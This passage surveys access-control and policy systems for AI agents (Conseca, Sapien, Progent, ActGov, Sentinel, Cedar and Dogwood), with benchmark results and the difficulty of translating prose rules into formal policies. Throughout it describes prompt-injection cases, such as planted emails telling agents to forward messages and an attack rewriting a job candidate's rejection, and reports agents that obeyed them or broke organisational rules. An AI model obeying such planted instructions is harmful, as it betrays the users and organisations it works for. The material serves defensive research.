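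A rule that stays the same for every task can permit too much for some tasks or too little for others. If the firm always permits `make_payment`, a planted instruction can trigger a payment while an agent is only listing invoices, but if the firm never permits it, the agents can't pay anybody.

### A new policy for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes writing a new policy for every request. Its system, Conseca, gives a language model the user's request, the tool descriptions and background facts that the developer trusts. The model writes a policy before the agent starts work, and an ordinary program checks each tool call against it. The model that writes the policy does not read incoming emails, web pages or tool results, so instructions planted in them cannot change the policy.

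In one example, Alice asks her agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Conseca's policy lets the agent send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The policy forbids deleting emails. Each rule comes with a written reason, which the agent receives when Conseca denies a call. According to the reason for the sending rule, the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the rule would also accept an outside address such as eve@work.com.example.net. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch such mismatches.

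They tested a prototype on 20 tasks involving files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five trials |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 |

They also planted an email containing a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a certain employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The test is small, and its authors wrote the tasks themselves.

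Conseca has difficulty with requests that refer the agent to a document for instructions. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email says, the model that writes the policy cannot read the email, so it has to guess which actions to permit.

### Rules that use what the agent finds

Many ordinary requests also depend on information that the agent finds while carrying them out. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. A list of allowed tools must include both, which permits a transfer of any amount to anyone. Conditions on the arguments don't solve this either, because the correct recipient and amount are unknown until the agent has read the transactions.

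Sapien, which Tsai and Bagdasarian also helped to develop, uses a language that can refer to earlier results. A policy for the refund could be:

```
list_transactions@history . send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(paid_me),

amount    = PREDICATE(was_paid))
```

The dot means "then", and `@history` stores the result of the first call under that name. `paid_me` and `was_paid` stand for short Python functions that compare the proposed recipient and amount with last week's incoming payments. Suppose the only such payment was $80 from Priya:

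| Proposed call, in order | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| Send Priya $80 without checking the transactions | Allow | Deny |
| List the transactions | Allow | Allow |
| Send $5,000 to an unknown account | Allow | Deny |
| Send Priya $80 | Allow | Allow |
| Send Priya $80 again | Allow | Deny |

The columns show each policy's verdict on the call. The last call fails under Sapien because the pattern contains only one transfer.

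In the published grammar, each function tests a single argument, so if Priya had sent $80 and Tom $500, this policy would let the agent send Priya $500.

A request to settle Northgate's invoice avoids the problem, because the user has named the payee:

```
read_invoices@inv . make_payment(payee="Northgate", amount=PREDICATE(is_due))

def is_due(amount):
    return any(i["payee"] == "Northgate" and i["amount"] == amount
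               for i in inv.result)
```

If the user wanted only a list of unpaid invoices, the policy would be `read_invoices*`, where the asterisk means "any number of times". Sapien would then block every payment, so the verdict on the same $9,000 payment depends on the task, as rule 7 requires. The full policy for settling the invoice would also need to include the request for approval and the ledger entry, or Sapien would block those too. The firm's other rules still apply, since a task can call for a payment that the manager has not approved.

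Patterns can also contain alternatives, or two sequences whose steps may interleave. Sapien then must work out which part of the pattern a call belongs to. Suppose an agent must forward a supplier's invoice and answer a question from Bob, and each job starts with an inbox search. After two searches, either search could be for either job, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. When the agent proposes to forward a message that only the second search found, Sapien drops the possibility that the first search was for the invoice. It denies a call only if no remaining possibility permits it.

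For delegated tasks, Sapien can leave a gap in the policy. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy permits only opening that page. Sapien then gives the page's text to the policy-writing model, which fills the gap. This exposes the model to outside text, which Conseca avoids. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has made the page part of the request, and that anyone able to edit the list could add a harmful task to it anyway. The argument is convincing for a list that only the user can edit, but less so for a shared inbox, where strangers can add text.

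Some conditions are impossible to check with ordinary code. If the task is to email Alice a summary of a document, Sapien can ask a model to judge, yes or no, whether the email summarises the document faithfully. The model receives only the two texts. An attacker who fools the model can change what the email contains, but the fixed part of the policy still permits only one email, to Alice.

### How many attacks Sapien rules out

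Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo, which has 97 mostly short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. They compared Sapien with a list of allowed tools that a model wrote for each task.

They assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, and checked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no question got a "yes", and treated any gap filled from text the attacker could influence as permitting everything. They did not count how often attacks fooled the agents.

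| Share of attacks ruled out | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The list of allowed tools does well on AgentDojo because many of the benchmark's attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks to target the tools each task requires. In one, the agent has to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation to hire. The agent has to write the feedback file to do the user's task, so the list must allow the tool that the attack uses.

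Sapien had little effect on task success. Depending on the model, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents with no policy. On the smaller set of Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury".

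The list of allowed tools was sometimes too loose and sometimes too strict. In one task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model that chose the allowed tools left out the email tool as too dangerous, and the task failed because one item needed a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the to-do list, then permitted an email only to the person who had sent it.

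With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 seconds without a policy to 679 seconds, mainly because a model had to write the policy first.

### Changing the rules, or only the facts

Progent, the system that did poorly against VIGIL on recorded runs, takes another approach to the same problem. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write rules about single tool calls and propose changes to them as the agent works. An SMT solver then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the following test:

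```
if A(P′) ⊆ A(P):   adopt P′ automatically
otherwise:         ask for approval
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and posting messages. This change needs approval because it expands the policy. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model limits messages to that name, and Progent accepts the change automatically. One of the emails then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows it and proposes adding the tool for sending emails, the solver identifies the change as an expansion.

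The attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, although the test setup approved every expansion. The first policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. These figures cover attacks that worked on a real agent, so they are not comparable with Sapien's, which cover attacks that a fully controlled agent could carry out. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but whoever approves them has to tell a genuine request in an email from a planted one.

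*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules fixed and changes only the facts they apply to. It describes each proposed call with a fixed set of fields, each limited to a few values. One field records whether the task's permissions include the tool, another whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text, and another whether the user still has to approve something. A program fills in the fields it can read from the system's state. A model fills in others, choosing only from the listed values, and the fixed rules determine the decision. Because the number of combinations is finite, a solver can check them all before the firm puts the rules into use.

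Zhang and colleagues had a model draft the rules from sample tasks and attacks, and people reviewed them. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks, they tested agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov, rules developed on AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, rules developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0.0% |

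The last row suggests that even a general set of fields does not produce general rules, so a firm would have to develop new rules, with new examples, for each kind of work.

### Facts missing from the agent's context

A message can fit the user's task and still break rule 8, which keeps files on a client under a deal embargo from trading staff. In a similar example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The personnel department has temporarily put the sheet there, and only its own staff and managers may read it. Nothing in the request or the files shows this restriction, so the agent shares all three.

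The paper calls an action a policy-invisible violation if the user asked for it, it fits the conversation, the tool results contain no information about the relevant policy, and it breaks one of the organisation's rules. The test set has 60 risky cases of eight kinds and 60 similar but harmless ones. In some of the risky cases, the recipient has left the company. In others, the agent deletes an email thread that matters to a current lawsuit, or combines a public document with a confidential one it read earlier.

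Each of the five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. The agents had instructions to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised these numbers. But a more cautious model would still lack the facts it needed.

The researchers therefore built Sentinel, an enforcer with access to a graph of the organisation. The graph contains people, documents, projects and groups, with labels such as "external" or "confidential". Before an action takes place, Sentinel adds its effects to a temporary copy of the graph and checks seven rules. Suppose an agent reads an overview written for partners and an internal financial report, then tries to email a combined summary to Tom, who works for a partner:

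1. Sentinel allows both readings and records the two documents as sources for the session.
2. When the agent proposes the email, Sentinel draws an arrow from each document to Tom in the copied graph.
3. The arrow from the overview is acceptable, but the arrow from the internal report leads to an outsider, so Sentinel blocks the email.

Sentinel would also block an email to Tom that used only the overview, because it treats everything the agent has read as a possible source.

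Across all the runs, Sentinel blocked 267 of 304 violations and raised five false alarms. A simple filter that searched the visible text for signs such as dollar amounts and words about salaries caught 40% of the violations. In these tests, Sentinel's graph contained every relevant fact. The researchers then removed people and documents from it at random, in a test where Sentinel caught everything with the full graph:

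| Share of the graph that remained | Violations caught, on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |

Removing only the labels that show how widely information may be distributed reduced the share to 40%. A company that wants this kind of protection therefore has to keep its staff directory and document labels up to date, which may take more work than writing the rules.

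### Rule 8 as a formal rule

Sentinel records sources for each session, but the payments firm also has to follow information from one agent to another. FORGE's Datalog rules can do this, because they track which events may have influenced which. With suitable names, rule 8 is:

```
Deny(m) :- Message(m, person), DependsOn(m, r), ReadFile(r, file),
           About(file, client), Embargo(client), Department(person, "trading").
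```

The first line uses the agents' recorded events, and the second uses the firm's own records. If a second agent receives a summary of an embargoed file, FORGE denies any message that this agent then writes to a trader, even if the message has nothing to do with the file. To cover messages to a mailing list, the policy would need another rule that looks up the list's members.

### The Chinese Wall

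Rule 8 separates two fixed departments. Financial firms also need barriers that depend on what a person has already read, because an adviser with inside knowledge of one oil company must not advise its competitor. The classic model of such a barrier comes from 1989, when Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, grouped files by company and companies by conflict of interest. Their rule for reading is:

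```
allow access to file r if, for every file c the user has already accessed:
    conflict_class(c) ≠ conflict_class(r)   or   company(c) = company(r)
```

Suppose an analyst who has read nothing so far makes three requests:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Allow | The analyst has no earlier knowledge |
| Bank A | Allow | Banks and oil companies do not compete |
| Oil Company B | Deny | The analyst has read a competitor's files |

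If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would have denied access to Oil Company A instead. Brewer and Nash show that a system of fixed clearances, as the military uses, cannot let analysts choose their first company freely and then bar them from its competitors. Such a system also keeps no record of what people have read, so if an analyst falls ill, nobody can tell from the clearances whether the colleague taking over has already read a competitor's files.

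The system has to keep one record for each user, rather than one for each program the user runs. Otherwise, a user could read about both oil companies by opening each company's files in a different program. The same problem would arise if a firm kept a separate record for each AI agent while the agents reported to one person. AgentCore's limits on sessions and history would also prevent a Dogwood rule from maintaining the wall for the length of a deal.

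Information can also cross the wall indirectly. Anna may read about Oil Company A and Bank A, while Ben may read about Oil Company B and Bank A. If Anna copies facts about Oil Company A into the bank's file, Ben can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore allow a user to write to a company's files only if the user cannot read confidential information about any other company. Under this rule, an analyst who has read about two companies cannot write to either company's files. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) considers the rule too restrictive and proposes letting the list of conflicts change over time, so that the system can add walls as information moves.

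Brewer and Nash also prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest group of competitors among its clients. Hiring that many human analysts is expensive, but a firm can easily start a separate agent for each client, provided the agents do not share memory or pass information to each other.

### Rules about whole classes

The firm's embargo also has to cover every type of file about a deal, including types that staff have not yet created. AgenticRei, the prototype that attaches duties to permissions, can state a rule for a whole class. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, one rule bans agents from reading protected health information. A separate file, called an ontology, defines how types of records relate:

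```
treatment plan       is a kind of   health record
genetic test result  is a kind of   health record
health record        is a kind of   protected health information
```

When an agent asks for a genetic test result, the engine infers that the result is protected health information and applies the ban. If the hospital introduces a new type of record, somebody adds a line to the ontology without changing the rule.

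Cedar's `in` operator can test whether something belongs to a group, directly or through other groups. Joshi and colleagues therefore go too far, in Cedar's case, when they say that a Cedar or Rego author would have to list every type in the policy or maintain a separate list. The caller has to supply Cedar's groups, but somebody has to maintain AgenticRei's ontology too. If nobody classifies a new type of record, the ban doesn't cover it in either Cedar or AgenticRei.

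### When rules conflict

An organisation's rules sometimes need exceptions. In another AgenticRei example, one of a company's rules bans all exports of regulated data, and a second permits an export if the agent has a credential from the compliance department. A priority statement makes the permission override the ban. The policy also names the authority whose credentials count, so a credential from anyone else has no effect.

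In Cedar, a forbid always wins, so the author has to write the exception into the ban itself. At the payments firm, the compliance officer might clear one trader to receive news of a deal:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when   { context.source_embargoed && context.recipient_is_trader }
unless { context.compliance_clearance };
```

The two designs suit different organisations. With Cedar, no permit written elsewhere can weaken the compliance department's ban. With AgenticRei, a department can add an exception without editing another department's rule, and the priority statement records which rule wins. But before relying on a ban, a reader has to look for priority statements that override it, and Joshi and colleagues say that Rei lacks tools for checking policies for conflicts in advance.

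### Company rules and team rules

MAPL, a policy language that Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, describe, goes further than Cedar and has no overrides at all. A team's policy extends its department's policy, which extends the company's. Each policy has allowed operations, forbidden operations and limits, and MAPL combines them so that a lower layer can only tighten the rules:

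| | Company | Payments team | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Payments, messages, file access | Payments, messages | Payments, messages |
| Forbidden | Messages to traders about embargoed deals | Payments to new payees abroad | Both |
| Largest payment | $50,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |

The payments team tried to raise the limit to $80,000, but MAPL uses the lower number. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy never permits a previously forbidden operation. A missing policy adds no restrictions, so if a department forgets to write one, its agents can do everything the layers above allow.

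For emergencies, administrators create temporary groups whose permissions expire. A group cannot lift a ban in the company's policy, so the company would have to plan for cleared traders when it writes the embargo rule.

This layering keeps the number of policies small only if most teams write no policy of their own. Rajagopalan and Rao say it does so because the number of departments grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, but the number of layers grows this way, not the number of departments. A company of 4,096 people in groups of eight has four layers and 512 teams at the bottom.

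Progent also lets an organisation set fixed rules above the policy for a task, but if one of these rules explicitly permits an action, Progent doesn't check the task's policy. If the payments firm wrote "allow payments under $10,000" at the upper level, Progent would allow a $9,000 payment without checking the task's policy, and rule 7 would have no effect. The firm's upper-level rules on payments should therefore all be bans.

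### Judgement and trusted facts

Of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of a text. Usually the agent was allowed to write a file or a message, and the attacker only had to change its contents. A formal rule can require that an email go to Alice after the agent has read the right document, but whether the email summarises the document faithfully is a matter of judgement. The firm can ask a model or a person to judge this, and treat a model's answer as uncertain, as with the detector for personal data in rule 6.

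The request may also be ambiguous. If a user asks an agent to reply to Bob and the inbox contains emails from two people called Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either. One of them could be an attacker who chose the name to exploit this. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user which Bob they mean.

Every system here also relies on whoever supplies the facts. In Conseca, the developer decides which facts the policy-writing model may use. If the developer trusts the addresses in the user's mailbox, the model can limit emails to one team instead of the whole company. But Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. Their prototype also trusts the names of files and folders, so anyone who can name a file could try to influence the policy.

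The policy for paying Northgate has a similar weakness. It accepts any amount that appears beside Northgate's name in the list of invoices. If a fraudster adds a false invoice for $9,000, Sapien allows the payment because the task calls for paying Northgate and the amount matches an invoice. If the fraudster has also changed the bank details stored for Northgate, the firm loses the money even though the agent followed the policy. The firm therefore has to control who can add invoices and change bank details as strictly as it controls who can edit the policy.

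## Does the formal rule say what the organisation meant?

Organisations write most of their rules in ordinary prose, so the rules have to be translated into a policy language before a policy engine can enforce them. Language models increasingly do this translation. In Sapien, for example, a model writes a policy for each task. A more expressive policy language can cover more of an organisation's rules, but it also creates more ways to mistranslate the same sentence.

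Suppose the payments firm's management adds the rule "no more than three payments a day". A day can be a calendar date or any 24 hours. A payment can be one that an agent has sent or one that the bank has completed. The limit can apply to each agent or to the whole team. That makes eight readings. They give different verdicts on the last request in this log, which dates from before the firm enforced any limit:

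| Time | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | A | Payment completed |
| Tuesday 08:00 | A | Payment completed |
| Tuesday 09:00 | A | The bank rejects the payment |
| Tuesday 10:00 | B | Payment completed |
| Tuesday 11:00 | A | The agent asks to pay |

With the 11:00 payment included, the counts and verdicts are:

| What counts | Same calendar day | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that agent A sent | 3, allow | 4, deny |
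| Payments that agent A completed | 2, allow | 3, allow |
| Payments that the team sent | 4, deny | 5, deny |
| Payments that the team completed | 3, allow | 4, deny |

Four readings allow the payment and four deny it. An unsure employee could ask a manager, but a policy engine applies whichever reading the translator chose.

Of the eight readings, Dogwood in AgentCore can express only the two that count a single agent's payments over the last 24 hours, and only if each agent keeps one session open. A translator that always had to produce a valid Dogwood rule would output one of those two, even if management meant the team's total for the calendar day.

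AWS advises authors to settle such questions in the prose. They should state whether a limit applies to attempts or outcomes, how long the window is, and whose actions count together. They should also check the boundary, since "more than three" and "at least three" differ by one action.

Conditions that mix "and" with "or" need care, according to AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*. Suppose a firm lets an agent pay "if the payee is an existing supplier or the amount is under $500 and a manager has approved". This may mean that every payment needs approval, or that only payments to new payees do.

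### One model drafts and another criticises

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline that translates an agent's instructions and an organisation's policy documents into Cedar. It has four steps:

1. A program turns the list of tools into a Cedar schema, which fixes the names and types that rules may use.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the schema, the instructions and the policy documents, and drafts the rules.
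3. Cedar's own tools check the draft for syntax errors, unknown names, rules that conflict and rules that have no effect. The model gets the errors back and can try again up to three times.
4. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the prose, and a second call to the same model reviews that judgement.

Only the fourth step concerns meaning, and it rests on a model's opinion.

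The test used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up and update simulated patient records. It has no safety rules of its own, so Hong and colleagues wrote 88 for an earlier study, with help from GPT-5.2, and hand-coded checks for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from that study through their Cedar rules. In the runs where the hand-coded checks were active, agents never broke any of the 23 rules. Cedar would still have blocked 167 of the 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of the 49 runs on tasks designed to provoke violations.

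Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written checks do, but they measured coverage by blocked runs, not by the number of rules translated. The policy document has 56 clauses, according to a comment in their policy files, and the files contain rules for 17 of them. The files also contain requirements, mostly about data formats, that another model copied from the code of the hand-written checks, so the blocked runs don't measure only how well the prose was translated.

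It is also unclear how many of the blocks were correct. Across all three sets of ordinary runs, agents tried to change a record in 259 runs, and Cedar would have blocked 253 of them. Many of these blocks may have been correct, since the two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm before any change. But a policy that wrongly forbade nearly every update would have produced much the same figures, and the study did not test whether agents could still do their work under the rules. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protection that is too strict.

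### Sentences that did not survive translation

Most of the sentences the pipeline left out concern what the agent writes or why it acts. They include instructions to summarise records instead of pasting them in full, to use tools only as needed, and not to fill in details the user never gave. Four of the document's eight sections produced no rules, including those on how the agent presents itself and explains its clinical reasoning. Cedar decides only on tool calls, so its rules don't cover replies to the user.

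Other sentences became rules only because the translation changed them or filled in a detail:

| Instruction | Cedar rule | Times the rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only what is needed | No query for more than 50 records | 139 |
| Check that a duplicate entry is intended | No duplicate entries | 89 |
| After a tool error, stop, report it and suggest safe next steps | No tool call after an error | 346 |

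According to a comment in the code, 50 records is a comfortable limit because legitimate queries usually ask for 10 or fewer. The limit doesn't depend on need, so the rule blocks a doctor who needs 60 records but permits an unnecessary query for 45. The ban on duplicates is absolute because the recorded runs include no way for a user to confirm a duplicate.

Part of the translation also lies outside Cedar. One rule forbids an agent to order medication until the user has confirmed a review of the patient's allergies. The Cedar rule tests one yes-or-no field, which separate code fills in by searching the user's earlier messages for words such as "allergy", "reviewed" and "none". Someone who checks only the Cedar rule would find nothing wrong with it, as with the `matching_approval` field in the payments firm's first Cedar rule.

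Two rules that each look reasonable can also block legitimate orders when combined. One rule forbids an agent from marking an order as "stat" (urgent) unless the user asked for urgency. Another, copied from the hand-written checks, forbids every priority except "stat", and it fired 280 times. Together they block any routine order that has a stated priority. A search for contradictions can miss this because urgent orders and orders with no stated priority still pass.

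### Setting a sentence aside instead of guessing

*VIGIL* also uses a language model to translate prose, but instructs the model to mark a rule as "Unsupported" if it cannot connect the rule to the material it receives. That material consists of the policy text, the permitted rule forms, and the actions and values found in the agent's recorded run. An ordinary program then rejects any draft that uses names not found in that material, and the user gets a report of the unsupported clauses.

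This stops the model from inventing an action, but the model can still misread a sentence. In one test case, a rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar. The translation left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single meeting. Every name in the faulty rule matched something in the run, so the program accepted the rule.

The structure of the rule language helps the model too. When the researchers removed the structured form that the model fills in, the share of violating runs detected fell from 95.8% to 90.3%. Without it, the model more often turned requirements about order into simple bans on a single action.

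According to AWS, its tool for writing Dogwood from prose first splits the document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express. It then has a model translate the rest, runs the Dogwood compiler on the results, and returns any errors to the model for a limited number of further attempts. The author receives each policy next to its original sentence, along with a list of the rules set aside.

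Two examples of rules that the tool sets aside are:

- "Agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest", because it names no particular action to permit or forbid.
- An instruction to remove Social Security numbers from a note before saving it, because a policy engine can allow or deny a call but not edit it.

AWS puts the sorting first because a model might otherwise turn such a sentence into a valid policy that enforces something else. The compiler would accept that policy, since it checks only the syntax and the names. AWS tells authors to compare each policy with its sentence themselves, and its own examples show why they should:

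- One sentence limits the total amount "transferred". The translation adds up requests, so it also counts transfers that fail. AWS considers this the safer reading for a cap.
- Another sentence bans dispute filings that contain a Social Security number. It gives no threshold, so the translation blocks a filing when a detector is at least 20% confident.
- A ban on transfers without a recent identity check becomes a permit for transfers with one.

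The last translation has the same weakness as AWS's private-bank demonstration, because any other permit for transfers would let an agent skip the identity check. A forbid with an "unless" condition would preserve the ban, but the compiler would accept either version.

### When do prose and policy agree?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes an exact standard for a correct translation, called mutual entailment. The prose N and the formal policy P must agree on every decision in every situation that can arise:

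```
for every reachable state s and every tool call c:
N allows c in s   if and only if   P allows c in s
```

A translation can be too strict or too lenient. Leaving "bulk" out of the calendar rule makes it too strict, because it then forbids single changes that the prose allows. The limit of 50 records is too strict for some queries and too lenient for others.

A solver can search for a state in which two formal policies disagree, much as Cedar's tools compare an old set of rules with a new one. It can't do this with N, because N is prose and no program can reliably compute what it allows. For "no more than three payments a day", four readings allow the 11:00 payment and four deny it, so no formal policy can agree with all of them, and someone has to pick a reading first. If a model picks the reading, or judges whether the translation is faithful, the check itself may be wrong. The same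 applies to the second model in the Cedar pipeline.

The paper therefore suggests three ways to relax the standard, each of which is an open research problem:

- Grounding means fixing what the words refer to, such as which websites are "trusted". The payments firm could define "day" and "payment" in a glossary, though it would find "sensitive" much harder to define.
- Checkability means restricting the prose or the formal language until a comparison becomes reliable. The firm could require every limit to name a window, an event and a group of agents.
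- Synthesis means building translators that come with a bound on how far the policy may differ from the prose, and that can update the policy when the prose changes.

A perfect translation would still reproduce mistakes in the prose. The VIGIL paper also reports confirmed violations in 34 of 216 runs with published "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. Some of these violations came from the instructions themselves. A package from NVIDIA set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. An example in a Cloudflare package broke the package's own rule on handling secrets.

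### One policy in three languages

Writing the same policy more than once is another way to look for mistakes. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, did this for four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law:

- An agent needs consent before it processes personal data for purposes such as marketing.
- It may use data only for declared purposes.
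- It may use only the data that a purpose requires.
- It may not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for its erasure.

They wrote a Python version to block an agent's actions as they happen, a Rego version that auditors can run on stored traces, and an MFOTL version as a formal reference. In MFOTL, the erasure principle is:

```
always ( erasure(s) → always not mentions(s) )
```

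Here s is the person concerned. MonPoly finds violations as the trace grows by looking for the reverse pattern, an event that mentions s after an erasure request for s.

Kahani and colleagues ran the versions on generated traces and compared which events each one flagged. The Python and MFOTL versions agreed on all 400 traces tested, and the Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720. This is good evidence against programming errors, such as a check that looks for consent after the action instead of before it.

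Agreement among the three versions is not evidence that the policy is right, because the same researchers wrote them all from one reading of the law, and any mistake in that reading would appear in each. For instance, the GDPR allows exceptions to erasure for purposes such as meeting legal obligations, but the basic rule omits them. If the law required a bank's agent to pass a customer's details to fraud investigators after an erasure request, all three versions would forbid it. Kahani and colleagues say that an organisation can add such exceptions, and they describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the law.

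The versions also depended on the same labels for the data in each event. In a separate test of the Python monitor, the researchers randomly removed 10% of the labels without changing the rules, and up to 12% of the violations in a category then got through.

A more informative comparison brought in a second reading of the law. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini the text of the GDPR, but not their rules, and asked it to judge 251 runs that a separate program had marked as violations. That program followed the researchers' reading. The model agreed with it on 88% of the runs overall, but much less often on consent:

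| Principle | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Erasure | 100% |
| Only necessary data | 99% |
| Declared purposes | 91% |
| Consent | 71% |

Kahani and colleagues attribute the disagreement on consent to real ambiguity about when a company needs it, for example when an agent uses a customer-support channel for another purpose. GPT-4o mini is a small model and may have misread the law, so the figures don't show which reading is correct, but they could help a lawyer decide which rule to review first.

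### Asking about cases

People who can't read a formal policy can still say what it should decide in a particular case. For "no more than three payments a day", three cases are enough to tell the eight readings apart:

| Case | If management would allow the payment | If management would deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A completed three payments yesterday evening and asks to pay this morning | A day is a calendar date | A day is any 24 hours |
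| Agent A sent three payments today, the bank rejected one, and A asks to pay again | Only completed payments count | Every payment sent counts |
| Agent B completed three payments today, and A asks to make its first | The limit is per agent | The limit is for the team |

Management should answer before seeing the formal rule's verdicts, which might otherwise influence the answers.

Software can produce some of these cases. SASY's *Confidence Report (experimental)* describes a tool that translates English rules into Datalog, generates a table of cases with their verdicts, and runs further checks to look for errors in the translation. This mode does not read the agent's code, so SASY recommends it for short, self-contained policies. Real requests can serve as cases too. AWS lets administrators run a temporal policy in a log-only mode, which records what the policy would have decided without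 blocking anything.

Cases reveal a misreading only if the result of at least one of them depends on it. The three cases above would not show whether the calendar day ends at midnight in New York or at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York. If the firm meant New York time but the rule used UTC, the firm would find out when an agent made a fourth payment at eight in the evening.

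## What is lost when a policy language can say more?

Software can check stateless rules against every possible request instead of a few test cases. A language with conditions on history loses much of this ability, and keeping the history takes money and effort.

### What a solver can prove about Cedar rules

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source toolkit that compares two versions of a Cedar policy. It turns both into logical formulas, and an SMT solver then looks for two kinds of request:

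```
newly allowed:  a request r where old(r) = deny   and new(r) = allow
newly denied:   a request r where old(r) = allow  and new(r) = deny
```

| Is any request newly allowed? | Is any request newly denied? | Verdict on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

If the solver proves that no request is newly allowed, the change grants nothing new, whatever the user, tool or amount.

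In an example from AWS, a shop's agent may give a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An administrator adds a condition that limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition loosens the policy, even though it looks stricter, because it narrows the exception. The agent can now discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, and the toolkit reports the change as "more permissive".

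The toolkit also finds faults within one version, such as a permit with contradictory conditions or a permit that a forbid cancels completely. Its developers proved that the translation into formulas is correct, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Any difference the toolkit reports is therefore real. AgentCore runs this kind of analysis when an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, and rejects a faulty set. It also hides from the agent any tool that the policies would always deny.

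### Why history defeats the comparison

According to InfoQ, AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions. Users of plain Cedar keep the full analysis. NVIDIA wants both the analysis and temporal rules. Raman's reasons for choosing Cedar include the path to temporal policies and "decidable policy comparison", which means that a program can always reach an answer when it compares policies.

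If the payments firm shortens the life of an approval from one hour to 30 minutes, its policy becomes stricter. But Dogwood passes the result of each temporal condition to Cedar as a true-or-false field, and nothing in the Cedar part connects "approved within 30 minutes" with "approved within an hour". A solver given only the Cedar part could construct a request where the first is true and the second is false, and it would report a newly allowed payment even though no such request can exist.

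A tool that avoids this error has to compare sequences of calls, because every verdict changes the history for later calls. If a new rule denies the request for approval, the payment that depends on it fails too. An agent with six tools can call them in about 60 million different sequences in ten steps, not counting differences in arguments. For full MFOTL, no program can determine in every case whether two policies ever give different verdicts.

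Restricted versions of the problem are easier. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) defined several decidable analyses of access policies in a changing environment.

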